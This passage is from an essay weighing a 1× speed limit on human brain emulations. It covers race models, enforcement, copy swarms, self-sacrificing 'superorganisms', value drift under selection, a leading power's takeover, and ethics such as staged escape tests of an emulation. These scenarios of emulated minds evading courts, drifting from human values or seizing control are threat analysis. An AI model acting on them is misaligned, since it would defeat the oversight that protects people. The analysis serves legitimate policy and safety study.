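The model's least expected result is that more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everybody knows everybody's. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Inspections that use step counters can show companies that a rival is running at 1× without showing how far its project has got, so the regulator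 should probably publish each company's running speed and keep its progress secret.

### What could hold the limit

Few companies could break the limit at first. By the online estimate, 1% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2026 could run only about 20 detailed emulations. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each AI company races harder when it has more competitors, at least if the industry's total danger stays the same.

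The same rule would have to cover all of those few companies. Gan models three companies going from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. They take 18 months if they race, a figure Gan borrows from a published scenario, and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing each may use for research. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for much of the racing, though Gan's estimates of its share range from 44% to over 90%, depending on the assumed danger and the order of the calculation.

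In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

Companies may restrain themselves if they fear the danger enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what safety measures can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and firms that show restraint do so because any breach would start a permanent race. At high risk,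 only restraint is stable.

This gives less support to a speed limit than it might seem to, because in the model the disaster harms the firms themselves, whereas much of the harm from overworked courts and outpaced regulators would fall on other people. A company could break the limit for years without suffering from either, so penalties would have to deter it, as fear of disaster does in the model.

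The threat of renewed racing also depends on detecting violations quickly. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate risk, firms can sustain restraint only if they see a rival's progress soon enough. An emulation at 5× gains four extra months of work for every month it goes unnoticed, so six months at a hidden site would yield two extra years. The need for quick detection need not contradict the warning from Armstrong and colleagues about information, because the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. When companies can retaliate, visibility helps deter violations. Disclosing speed but not progress provides some of that benefit while revealing less about who is close to winning.

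Sharing the winnings would reduce the temptation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model of Armstrong and colleagues to an agreement under which AI companies share extreme profits. If the winner in the two-team case above keeps two-thirds of the prize and the loser gets one-third, losing is worth half as much as winning, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and the predicted chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. Hanson suggested in 2008 that companies could get a similar effect by owning large shares in each other. Neither arrangement helps much if the winner wants military or political power, which is harder to divide.

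The penalty needed to deter a company depends on the chance of catching it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which teams share each round's market in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety earns nothing in any round when it is exposed. If one of two companies runs at 5× and the other at 1×, the fast one takes five-sixths of the market instead of half. Cheating then pays unless the chance of exposure is above 40% in each round. If exposure also brought a fine equal to ten rounds of normal income, a 6% chance would be enough to deter cheating. Both percentages would be higher if the race also had a final prize for the winner.

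Fines work only on companies within a government's reach. In 1994 Hanson objected that other countries would go ahead anyway, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty likewise describes superintelligence as a coordination problem among states that don't want to fall behind their rivals. MIRI models its treaty on the nuclear non-proliferation agreements. Hanson had rejected the nuclear comparison for emulations, arguing that nuclear weapons are only good for war, while people would adopt emulations to lower their costs. His objection is fair, and it makes the speed limit harder to hold, because a country could break it for peaceful reasons. Shulman, who expected an arms race, preferred treaties backed by inspection to trusting the motives of whoever was ahead.

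Governments could enforce such a treaty by refusing to buy goods made with fast emulations, but this would be hard to apply to the work that gains most from speed. Shulman imagined a secret project whose fast emulations write books, music and games, which an ordinary company then sells online without mentioning who made them. Customs officers could not stop those sales. Restricting access to chips looks more practical, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. A talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, also discusses destroying a violator's infrastructure. That may be proportionate to a threat of human extinction, but few governments would bomb a data centre to stop an emulation from running at twice human speed.

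### When cheating would hardly pay

There is pressure to break the limit only if someone wants the extra work badly enough, which is doubtful for detailed emulations. The online estimate compares an emulation with a senior human professional at $200 an hour. For the same work, the emulation costs 200 times as much at 1× and 40 times as much at 5×. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents' worth of computing, while the emulation needs several hours at up to $40,000 an hour. A company that broke the limit to make this work somewhat less expensive would risk its licence, when it could lawfully buy fast work from an AI.

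Some customers would remain, perhaps a government that wants more hours from a few officials it trusts completely, or a company founder's heirs who want the founder's own judgment on a takeover. Miller expected rich individuals to build the first emulation at a loss for the prestige, but they would gain no prestige from speeding one up in secret.

Cheap AI would put a different pressure on the law if emulations were held at 1× while AI models could run at any speed. Owners of emulations would then have good reason to demand repeal and little reason to cheat. A contributor to *A world of competing human emulations* asks who would win if one company or government used only human uploads while another gave up all resemblance to human minds to get more intelligence. Owners could put the same question to a legislature.

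High cost would also stop deterring violations once emulations could be heavily compressed. An emulation that needed eight H100s to run at 1× would cost about $16 per subjective hour at $2 per chip-hour, well below a professional's wage. Even if AI remained cheaper for most tasks, many more people could afford an emulation, and some would have a reason to exceed the limit, such as a deadline or a rival.

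## Whether a speed limit keeps emulations as safe as claimed

Even if every operator obeyed a 1× limit, emulations might be less safe than the argument from a human-level start implies. The limit directly supports the argument's claims that the transition would be slower and that each emulation, taken individually, would have human abilities. It does much less to restrict what large groups of emulations could do, and it has almost no effect on anyone's motives.

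### What the limit secures

At 1×, an emulation cannot experience more time than has passed since its scan. This matters for problems that take years to develop. If digital life tended to make people paranoid after five years, an emulation running at 1,000× would reach that point in under two days. At 1×, relatives, doctors and inspectors would have five years in which to notice. The first emulation would also always have run the longest, so if it developed a problem, people would know to watch for it in those started later.

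*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point about the technology as a whole. Researchers will very probably emulate simple animals before people, which should give society some notice. A speed limit would also keep events gradual after the first human emulation, but only if developers waited to see how that emulation fared before starting more. If a company started a million copies of one person in the same month, they would all reach their fifth year together.

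The limit also makes a lead less valuable. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines a project four years ahead of its rival, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulations ran at 1,000×, the project would have 4,000 years of thinking time. Salamon hopes it would use that time for safety research, but it could equally use it to plan how to stay ahead. At 1×, the same lead would give each emulation four years.

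A speed limit would give people outside the computers a more stable world. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property came as often as they have in the past, but on a digital timescale, an ordinary human life would contain an implausible number of them. For example, a society with one upheaval every 50 subjective years would have one every 18 days at 1,000×, and a person who lived to 80 would have to survive 1,600 of them, compared with one or two at 1×.

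Institutions could also keep learning by trial and error. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects very fast change to prevent this. A legislature could pass a bad law on emulations' inheritance rights, watch it fail for a year, and amend it before anyone had lived a whole life under it.

### A thousand copies at human speed

An operator who can't lawfully run one emulation at 1,000× can still run 1,000 copies at 1×. If an emulation's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, as Hanson expects, the two options cost about the same. The table compares them over one clock year.

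| | 1,000 copies at 1× | One mind at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| Total thought | 1,000 subjective years | 1,000 subjective years |
| Longest line of thought in one mind | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| Clock time for one mind to think through a five-year plan | 5 years | Under 2 days |
| How ideas pass from one part of the work to another | Messages between copies | One mind's memory |

The limit protects well against long secret planning and against a single mind working far ahead of everyone else in some theory, because copies cannot shorten work in which every step depends on the one before. Protection is poor for tasks that copies can easily divide among themselves, such as searching software for weaknesses or watching a population. Copies are better than speed for persuasion, since a thousand copies could talk to a thousand voters in the same afternoon, while one mind at 1,000× would spend most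 of that time waiting for voters to speak.

Copies are easier to investigate than a single fast mind, which can plan without writing anything down. Copies have to send each other messages, and a court could order the operator to produce those messages. Any copy might also inform on the others. That may not help much at first, because copies started from the same saved state an hour ago will probably all make the same choice, but they are more likely to disagree after a year of separate experience.

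A defender of the limit could say that a thousand people working at human speed is nothing new. Companies of that size exist, they move slowly relative to their own members, and existing law can deal with them. *Superintelligence 5* reports finding little evidence on how much more intelligent human groups become as they grow. The comparison with companies is fair for a thousand copies, but it is a poor guide to a million copies that share a history and trust one another, because rivalry and misunderstanding are much of what slows companies down.

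Hardware would limit the number of emulations for a while. A thousand detailed emulations would need 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many leading AI chips as Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. If compression reduced the requirement to eight chips per emulation, a thousand emulations would need 8,000 chips.

At that stage, the law would probably need to limit numbers as well. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either give up "one person, one vote" or regulate their production. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of online essays on AI and ethics, proposes that the original person and all the copies share a single vote. This would protect elections from mass copying, but it would not limit the copies' combined labour, wealth or powers of persuasion.

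A cap on population growth might do more. If 1,000 emulations doubled in number every month, there would be about four million after a year, and they could overwhelm the courts without any exceeding 1×. If the law allowed the population to grow by at most half each year, the same increase would take about 20 years. For detailed emulations, growth would be easier to check than speed, because every additional copy needs roughly 20,000 more chips. But the cap would also close off the main lawful way to get more work done under a speed limit, giving operators even more reason to cheat.

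### Groups that sacrifice their members

A group of copies could be more dangerous than a company if each member cared more about the group than about its own survival. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, calls such a group a superorganism and argues that competition would favour it.

The advantage comes from deleting copies freely. The group saves an emulation when it is rested and concentrating well. For each short job, the group starts a copy from that state, deletes it when the job is done and gives the hardware to the next copy. No copy runs long enough to get tired or bored. If a person has three really good hours in a day, hardware running fresh copies at 1× could provide 24. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods,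 keep the best and delete the rest. To keep its members loyal, it could test them in staged situations and delete each one before experience changed its values.

Most people would presumably refuse to live like this, but some might agree. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somebody with that view may regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

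Competing companies would make more copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. At that point, even a modest gain in productivity would let one group outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insisted on surviving could no longer afford to run. A country could ban the practice, but it might then fall behind countries that allowed it.

None of this requires an emulation to run faster than 1×. The limit would slow the teaching experiments, since a year's course would take a year. But an operator who can't run emulations faster has more reason to get extra work from restarts, so the limit might encourage self-sacrificing groups. It might also prolong the competition that selects for them. *Superintelligence 27* lists this as a drawback of any slow transition, because it becomes more likely that several powers end up competing and none wins.

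Such groups would also be hard to punish, because a copy that expects to be deleted at five o'clock has no reason to fear prison. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may have to threaten the group's goals, or whoever created it. Penalties for breaking a speed limit should therefore fall mainly on the operator's money, hardware and licences. Even these may fail against a group spread over several countries, since no single state could reach all of it.

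Shulman thinks self-sacrificing groups make it easier for one power to take control of the world. A ruler could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with identical loyal copies, perhaps one for every resident. In a war, the group might accept losing 90% of its members because it could soon replace them on new hardware built with the spoils.

The same abilities could help enforce rules. Two countries that distrusted each other could police a treaty with joint teams of copies from both. Team members would send only short public messages and regularly return to a saved state, so neither country could use them as spies. Bostrom and Shulman describe an inspector that examines everything inside a private computer, reports whether it found a crime, and discards its memory of the visit. Such an inspector could check an emulation's speed without keeping any record of its thoughts, which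 would ease the privacy problem with hardware monitoring. But the public would have to trust a police force of copies and whoever chose the person to copy.

Hanson doubts that selection would go so far. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that values are more unified within one organism's brain than across a family or a species, and more unified within a team or firm than across a nation. Copies that do different jobs in different places will develop different values, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of work. Restarting everyone from one saved state would avoid this, but the group would lose what its members had learned. There may be no way to merge a copy that has become a good surgeon with one that has become a good lawyer, and a copy trained to do both may be worse at each.

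Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it can no longer pay to run. Farmers have long lived knowing that a bad harvest might starve them, without having to be devoted to a collective. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other groups. Hanson concedes in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the workers in one trade might all be copies of the same highly trained emulation, which would make it somewhat easier for them to cooperate.

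Hanson and Shulman had already argued about this in 2008, during Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky. In Hanson's scenario, companies evicted millions of copies from their hardware when their skills went out of date. Shulman replied that if owners had methods strong enough to make whole lineages accept eviction, a leading power could use the same methods to take over the world. Hanson thought much milder methods would be enough, such as devices that disable a body due for repossession, or hiring only emulations with no history of revolt. Shulman asked how likely a takeover was if a secret government project had a six-month lead. Hanson answered that the milder methods were like repossessing a car or checking a job applicant's record, which don't lead to a world dictatorship. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how a takeover could happen, but that explaining it would take several posts.

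The limit reduces the danger from a six-month lead, which would amount to 500 years of thought at 1,000× speed. Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that a superorganism the size of a civilisation would form, but much smaller groups could make a speed law hard to enforce. The workforce of identical specialists he expects might be large enough to ignore personal penalties and overwhelm a local court.

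### Breeding better brains

An emulation's abilities could change after it is created. Shulman suggests that operators could alter the simulation to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would impair the emulation or make it mentally ill, but a few might improve it. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that nobody can cleanly improve one part. But evolution improved brains by trying variations and keeping what worked, and an operator could do the same by making many altered copies, testing them on hard problems and using the best one as the starting point for the next round.

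This threatens both human abilities and human motives, because the test measures only performance. If each round adds one unit of ability and shifts the emulation's values by one unit in a random direction, then after 100 rounds ability has risen by 100 units, while values have typically moved about ten, since random shifts partly cancel. Values move further if the test happens to reward a particular change. For example, emulations that care less about other people may be less easily distracted. If this adds even 0.3 units a round in the same direction, values move about 30 units. The operator may never notice, since every winner does excellent work.

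Running emulations at 1× would slow this process if each round took a long time to test. Suppose it takes six subjective months to tell whether an altered emulation does better research. Twenty rounds would take less than four days at 1,000×, but ten years at 1×. At the slower speed, human supervisors could study each generation before the next one existed, and the improved emulations would have time to work out how to protect their own values.

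The operator could try to compensate by testing more variants at once. The next table shows the expected gain from keeping the best one, assuming the variants' scores follow a bell curve. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

| Variants per round | Gain if alterations are neutral on average | Gain if the average alteration lowers the score by two standard deviations |
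|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

The last column is probably more realistic, since most alterations would do harm. There, going from 100 variants to a million makes each round between five and six times as productive. That is a large gain, but far less than the factor of 1,000 the operator loses by running at 1×.

The speed limit offers little protection if the tests used to select emulations are short. An operator selecting for quick puzzle-solving might need only an hour per round and could finish 20 rounds in a day without breaking the law. The resulting emulation might be a quality superintelligence, able to think thoughts no human could, while still running at 1×.

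Defenders could reply that the law can ban alterations separately, and that the registration a speed limit needs would help inspectors find violations. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting an earlier saved state of the emulation examine the effects of a change and veto it. The original scan should probably do this, because a state saved after 50 rounds may share the distorted values. These safeguards are useful but would have to be added to the speed limit. They would also need to bind everyone able to alter an emulation, since Shulman expects competition to push operators into risky changes.

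### Errors in how an emulation learns

An emulation's motives can change without anyone deliberately altering it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes how neurons pass signals over milliseconds from the learning rules by which they change over hours and days. Scientists understand the signalling fairly well, and it seems robust, because people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The learning rules are less well understood and appear more delicate. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects how people think.

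An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem like the right person for the first hour and then gradually change, as a person might after years on a drug. The post suggests that uploading could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". According to *Superintelligence 27*, copying a person's values may also require a more accurate emulation than making a useful worker does. If so, an operator could have a commercially successful emulation whose values were already wrong.

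A related danger is that developers who can't measure some part of the brain may fill the gap with a neural network and train it until the whole system performs well. Training a system to be useful is easier than making it learn and change as a particular human would. The emulation might behave like the person for half a minute, then become steadily stranger as the network kept learning.

The limit gives people time to notice such errors, but it also slows testing. A developer who wanted to show that an emulation stays sane for five years would have to wait five years, under pressure from investors and rivals to release it sooner. The regulator could license fast trial runs, but an emulated person would have to live through those years as a test subject.

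Defenders might answer that ordinary people also differ in their genes and take drugs that affect their brains, and the great majority are not dangerous. An emulation error of similar size might produce a person a little odd or forgetful but well within the human range. That seems reasonable for small errors in one emulation, but it is less reassuring when a million copies have the same fault, or when an error pushes the simulated brain into a state no biological brain can reach.

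### Human motives and unequal power

A perfect copy would still have human faults. *3. Uploading* argues that human values don't guarantee that uploads would be safe, because having human desires is different from wanting what is good for other people. Stalin had human desires, and people would not need locks or police if everyone cared about everyone else. The essay argues that laws work on people with ordinary abilities, who can't easily overpower their neighbours or escape the courts. Even a fairly moral person might become a tyrant after gaining much greater powers than everyone else, and it argues that great luxury in a virtual world probably wouldn't satisfy such a person.

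The essay acknowledges that autocrats may be a biased sample, since people who seek power are more likely to get it. The first emulations may be a biased sample too. Scanning will probably destroy the original brain, so the first volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks. 80,000 Hours also questions whether human motives would survive in the strange surroundings of a computer.

A speed limit would keep emulations closer to equality with humans. A single emulation at 1× still needs other people's cooperation, can't spend a century preparing for a trial and has reason to fear a court. But *3. Uploading* lists speed as only one of several digital advantages, along with backups, copying, merging, self-improvement and much faster communication. It suggests that society should either forbid these abilities or attach conditions to them, such as a loss of mental privacy. It also suggests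 that keeping order among minds of very different ability would require a legal system run by a well-aligned AI smarter than any of them. A speed limit would also restrict digital minds, but much less than these measures would.

The limit also doesn't restrict the power of whoever controls the emulations. An owner with 100,000 loyal copies has far more power than an ordinary employer, even if each copy can't leave the company's computers and so has less power than an ordinary employee. If the owner is also an emulation, it won't die of old age, so even at 1× it could wait for its opponents to die. 80,000 Hours worries that digital people could lock in their values for a very long time, possibly under a stable totalitarian government.

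Shulman replies that people could choose the first emulations for their good character, then test and train them carefully. An examiner could start an emulation from the same saved state a thousand times and offer it a different bribe each time. The tests could run side by side, so the speed limit would hardly slow them. Salamon thinks such testing, combined with carefully designed roles, could make emulated people far more predictable than individuals have ever been.

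Testing seems better suited to finding out whether someone will take a bribe than whether they would abuse great power, because an examiner can only pretend to hand over that power and a clever candidate may realise this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also doubts that emulations would be easier to trust than AI, since developers can already see far more of what happens inside language models and will have tested them much more. Defenders can point to people's long experience with other humans, but none of those humans had thousands of copies.

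### Help for other AI before the limit applies

Research on emulation could be dangerous before there are any emulations for a speed limit to slow down. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expects a crude method to produce a distorted, roughly human mind before anyone achieves a faithful copy. He thinks the research would probably help people build neuromorphic AI even earlier, which borrows from the brain without copying a whole one. Bostrom considers this less safe than other kinds of AI. It would have some of the brain's ability to learn but not the values of any particular person.

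A complete emulation must get thousands of things right at once, including the parts of the brain responsible for fear, affection and conscience, while an AI developer might need only one, such as an efficient way for neurons to learn from a few examples. Researchers would probably find many of these pieces years before they completed an emulation. They could also train AI systems to imitate recordings of brain activity, without understanding how the brain works.

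The specimen offence would not cover such a system, because it applies only to a program that can converse or work as a particular person. An AI using a borrowed learning rule could therefore lawfully run at any speed. The limit might draw money towards this kind of AI, because an unrestricted AI would probably earn an investor more than an emulation built from the same research but held to 1×.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* gives two replies in defense of emulation. Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that the research might not help AI very much, because a project can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. The second reply is that if the research does bring dangers forward, people would at least face them while AI was weaker and easier to manage. Eckersley and Sandberg likewise suggest that scanning brains may be safer before neuroscientists fully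 understand them, though they are less confident of this than of their other views.

In practice, it's hard to copy a brain without learning anything about it, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful part of one. Salamon points out that better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up both emulation and brain-like AI, but is unsure which would gain more.

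AI's recent progress has weakened both sides of this argument, because it's too late to face the danger while AI is still weak, and AI developers have less to gain from brain research than they would have had in 2014. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That figure is very rough and could be badly wrong if the brain uses some powerful method that AI developers haven't found. On present evidence, spillover seems a smaller danger than mass copying or unequal power.

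### How a 1× limit changes each risk

The table assumes that everyone obeys the limit and that the law places no other restrictions on emulations. Its judgments are inferences from the arguments above.

| Risk | Effect of the limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One mind plans for years while outsiders live through days | Reduces | A year of thought takes a year |
| A leading project turns a short head start into centuries of thought | Reduces | Each mind gains only the length of the lead |
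| An emulation's personality changes before anyone notices | Reduces | Observers have as much time as the emulation |
| Selection among altered emulations, with long tests | Reduces | Larger test groups only partly replace speed |
| Selection among altered emulations, with short tests | Leaves unchanged | A round may take only an hour at 1× |
| An owner or emulated ruler abuses power over others | Leaves mostly unchanged | Power can come from numbers, wealth and long life |
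| Partial brain models help other AI | Leaves unchanged or may worsen | The limit doesn't cover them, and investors may prefer them |
| Mass copying overwhelms courts or elections | May worsen | Operators replace speed with numbers |
| Self-sacrificing groups gain an advantage | May worsen | Restarting copies becomes a lawful substitute for speed |
| Developers release emulations before testing them fully | May worsen | A five-year test takes five years |

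## Whether it is fair to slow emulated people

If an emulation is a person, a speed limit slows down somebody who may have done nothing wrong, rather than just restricting a machine's owner as an emissions rule does. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the philosophers Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that a human emulation would be conscious and have interests of its own. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that those interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. Bostrom and Shulman go further, tentatively holding that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious.

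A speed limit could harm emulated people by leaving them fewer subjective years before a given date, reducing their earnings or influence, or cutting them off from faster minds.

### What an emulated person would lose

Slowing an emulated person down does not by itself shorten their life. According to Bostrom and Shulman, running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. Eighty subjective years therefore contain as much life at 1× as at 5×, but take 80 clock years instead of 16. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes death as the irreversible stopping of experience and identity, and slowing an emulation does not stop either of them.

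The limit does shorten a life if a calendar date, an accident or a bill ends it:

| What ends the emulation's life | Subjective years at 1× | Subjective years at 5× |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches 80 subjective years | 80 | 80 |
| Its hardware lease runs out after 10 clock years | 10 | 50 |
| An accident, with a 1% chance each clock year | 100 on average | 500 on average |
| It spends $1 billion on a cluster at $40,000 an hour | 2.9 | 14.3 |

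The last row follows from the earlier estimate that a detailed emulation needs the whole cluster at either speed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, treat subjective time as the correct measure of what somebody gains from a longer life. They also point out that digital people, unlike humans, could buy faster hardware to fit more life into each calendar year. A speed limit would take that option away.

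It doesn't seem enough to defend speed limits by saying that nobody owes emulations more time than humans get. If a government banned a drug that made human lives five times longer, most people would think they had lost something, even though they would still have a normal lifespan.

If the limit ends and the emulation is still running, most of the lost years are only postponed. An emulation with few ties to the outside world could ask to be paused until the limit ended and lose none of its own life, if it could trust somebody to restart it. But an emulation couldn't recover anything tied to a date, such as the chance to finish a book while its mother was alive to read it.

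An emulation paid by the subjective hour earns a fifth as much per calendar year at 1× as at 5×. If a company owns the emulation and keeps its wages, the company bears the loss. An emulation's influence depends on its speed relative to others. Hanson expects faster emulations to be richer and fill the top jobs. If so, they would probably have higher status too, as a discussion on Overcoming Bias suggests. A limit on every emulation in a country would leave their ranking among themselves roughly unchanged, but they would lose influence relative to AI systems and to emulations in countries without a limit.

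### Sandberg's argument about taking part in society

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, argues that people who run at very different speeds have trouble living in the same society. Friendship, work and politics all depend on interaction. For an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed, an hour-long meeting seems to last 3.6 seconds, and the emulation may miss it. At 1,000× human speed, the same meeting seems to last almost six weeks, and a human who pauses for two seconds before answering keeps the emulation waiting for what feels like 33 minutes. Signal delays also isolate fast emulations from one another when they are far apart.

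Sandberg concludes that emulated people need to be able to interact in real time if they are to have human rights, because those rights usually involve dealing with other people and institutions. They may also have a right to contact with the world outside their simulation. Contact inside the simulation isn't enough, because events outside can affect the simulation much more than its inhabitants can affect events outside.

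This is a good argument against running people too slowly, and it implies that a 1× limit would do little harm to emulations' relations with humans. It is a much weaker argument for forbidding higher speeds, because a fast emulation that controls its own speed could slow down for a meeting and speed up afterwards, which gives it the access Sandberg asks for.

The limit might even cause the separation that Sandberg worries about if an emulation's friends lived abroad and ran at 5×. In a conversation that felt to them like an hour, the emulation would have 12 minutes to follow and reply. They could slow down for it, but some would eventually stop bothering.

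### A right to human speed and a duty not to exceed it

George Dvorsky's Gizmodo article *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg raised the question of "time-rate rights", such as a right to live in real time. Dvorsky wanted to add them to a list of rights for emulations that already included privacy and not being shut down against one's will.

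A right to run at 1× requires someone else to provide enough computing power, while a speed limit forbids an emulation from using computing power it may already have. A law could contain either rule without the other. A law that combined the right with a 1× limit would keep every emulation at exactly 1×, unless emulations could give up the right.

In *Random Rights Are Bad*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticises the proposed right to run in real time. He imagines a law that entitles every diner to unlimited drinks, a waiter, cloth napkins and a window seat. Food trucks would close, and people who wanted a cheap lunch would have to go to expensive restaurants or do without. Similarly, suppose an emulation would choose to live at a thousandth of human speed because it could afford no more. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so requiring it to run in real time would multiply its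 cost by about a thousand, and far fewer such emulations would exist.

The factor of a thousand is probably too high for early hardware because, as AI Impacts noted, slowing an emulation hardly reduces the memory it needs. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Commenters on the post replied that a right can be waived. Emulations could still choose a slow, cheap life, and the right would protect those who had not chosen it. Hanson had complained that Sandberg's reasoning would forbid people to live in remote places or refuse to buy a smartphone. One commenter answered that it would only prevent others from forcing people to live remotely or go without a smartphone.

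This reply works for the right to human speed but not for the speed limit, because an emulation can't waive a prohibition. The right may also need protection, since an employer could refuse to hire anyone who didn't waive it. A sensible rule might let emulations withdraw the waiver at any time, with enough money set aside to bring them back to 1×.

Another commenter took Hanson to be defending rich emulations who run too fast for poor ones to reach them. On this reading, the fast emulations are like rich people who move to an island that only private jets can reach. The poor may be worse off without their company, but have no right to keep them on the mainland. The comparison leaves out what the fast emulations could do to those they left behind. With a trial three months away, an emulation running at 1,000× human speed would have about 250 subjective years to prepare, an advantage that moving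 to an island doesn't give.

Hanson accepts that people sometimes benefit from having fewer options, but he wants a specific argument in each case. For example, two companies may both gain if neither can pay for a faster negotiator. The main argument for a speed limit is different, because the limit would restrict emulations largely for other people's benefit.

### Equal treatment

Bostrom and Shulman offer two principles about beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status even if one was born and the other was started from a file.

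A law that forbids thinking faster than 1× formally applies to humans and emulations alike, but only emulations can break it. One test of its fairness is to imagine a brain implant that lets biological people think at 5×. If the legislature would allow people to use the implant at that speed, it is discriminating by substrate. The specimen offence fails this test because it covers only programs made from brain scans or trained to imitate them.

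Equal status doesn't always require identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman expect that freedom of thought will need some adaptation for minds with superhuman abilities, and compare this to campaign finance laws that restrict the speech of billionaires. A speed limit could be such an adaptation. But campaign finance laws let billionaires talk as much as they like in private, so the comparison supports slowing emulations only while they litigate, lobby or trade. That would be fairer than a general limit but hard to enforce, because an emulation could prepare its case at 1,000 times human speed the night before.

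Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same rule for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would probably ration births or require parents to put up money for each child. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, perhaps by making all copies of a person share one vote. Similar rules may then be fair for emulations, which really could multiply this way.

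The speed law needs a rule for how copies vote, because emulations should have a say in a law that restricts them. If every copy had a vote, an operator in a country with ten million voters could start ten million copies of one opponent of the limit and control half the electorate. Denying emulations the vote would bind them to a law they had no part in making. A single vote shared by all copies of a person avoids both problems at first, but it becomes less fair as the copies diverge, since two that separated 20 years ago may disagree about many things, including the speed limit.

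Limiting emulations to 1×, ordinary human speed, makes democracy easier in one respect, because everyone experiences a government's four-year term as four years. An emulated citizen running at 1,000× would experience 4,000 years before they could vote that government out.

### Safety measures that wrong the people they restrain

Bradley and Saad argue that it would be extremely hard to make a new mind safe without mistreating it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To test her values, OpenMind repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped. If she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again.

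Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in the company's treatment of Emma, including confinement, surveillance and denying her a vote. The closest to a speed limit is stunting, which means holding back a person's abilities for reasons that don't benefit them. The company stunts Emma by reversing any gain in her abilities that is larger than it allows in one step.

Bradley and Saad focus on shaping an AI's goals and set aside safety methods that limit capabilities, so applying their argument to a speed limit is an inference. The limit resembles stunting because it holds emulations back largely for the sake of others. But it is far milder than what happens to Emma, because it leaves an emulation's memories, values and human abilities alone, and the operator could undo it by changing a setting.

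A limit could also protect emulations from their owners, which may be the best argument for it from an emulated person's own point of view. One stage of Emma's testing takes about 10 million subjective years and just under two clock years. At 1×, OpenMind would have needed more than five million copies running at once to finish in the same time, which would be expensive and hard to hide. At 1,000×, a cruel operator could put someone through five and a half years of solitary confinement between Friday evening and Sunday evening. At 1×, the confinement would last two days, and rescuers would have a chance to arrive in time.

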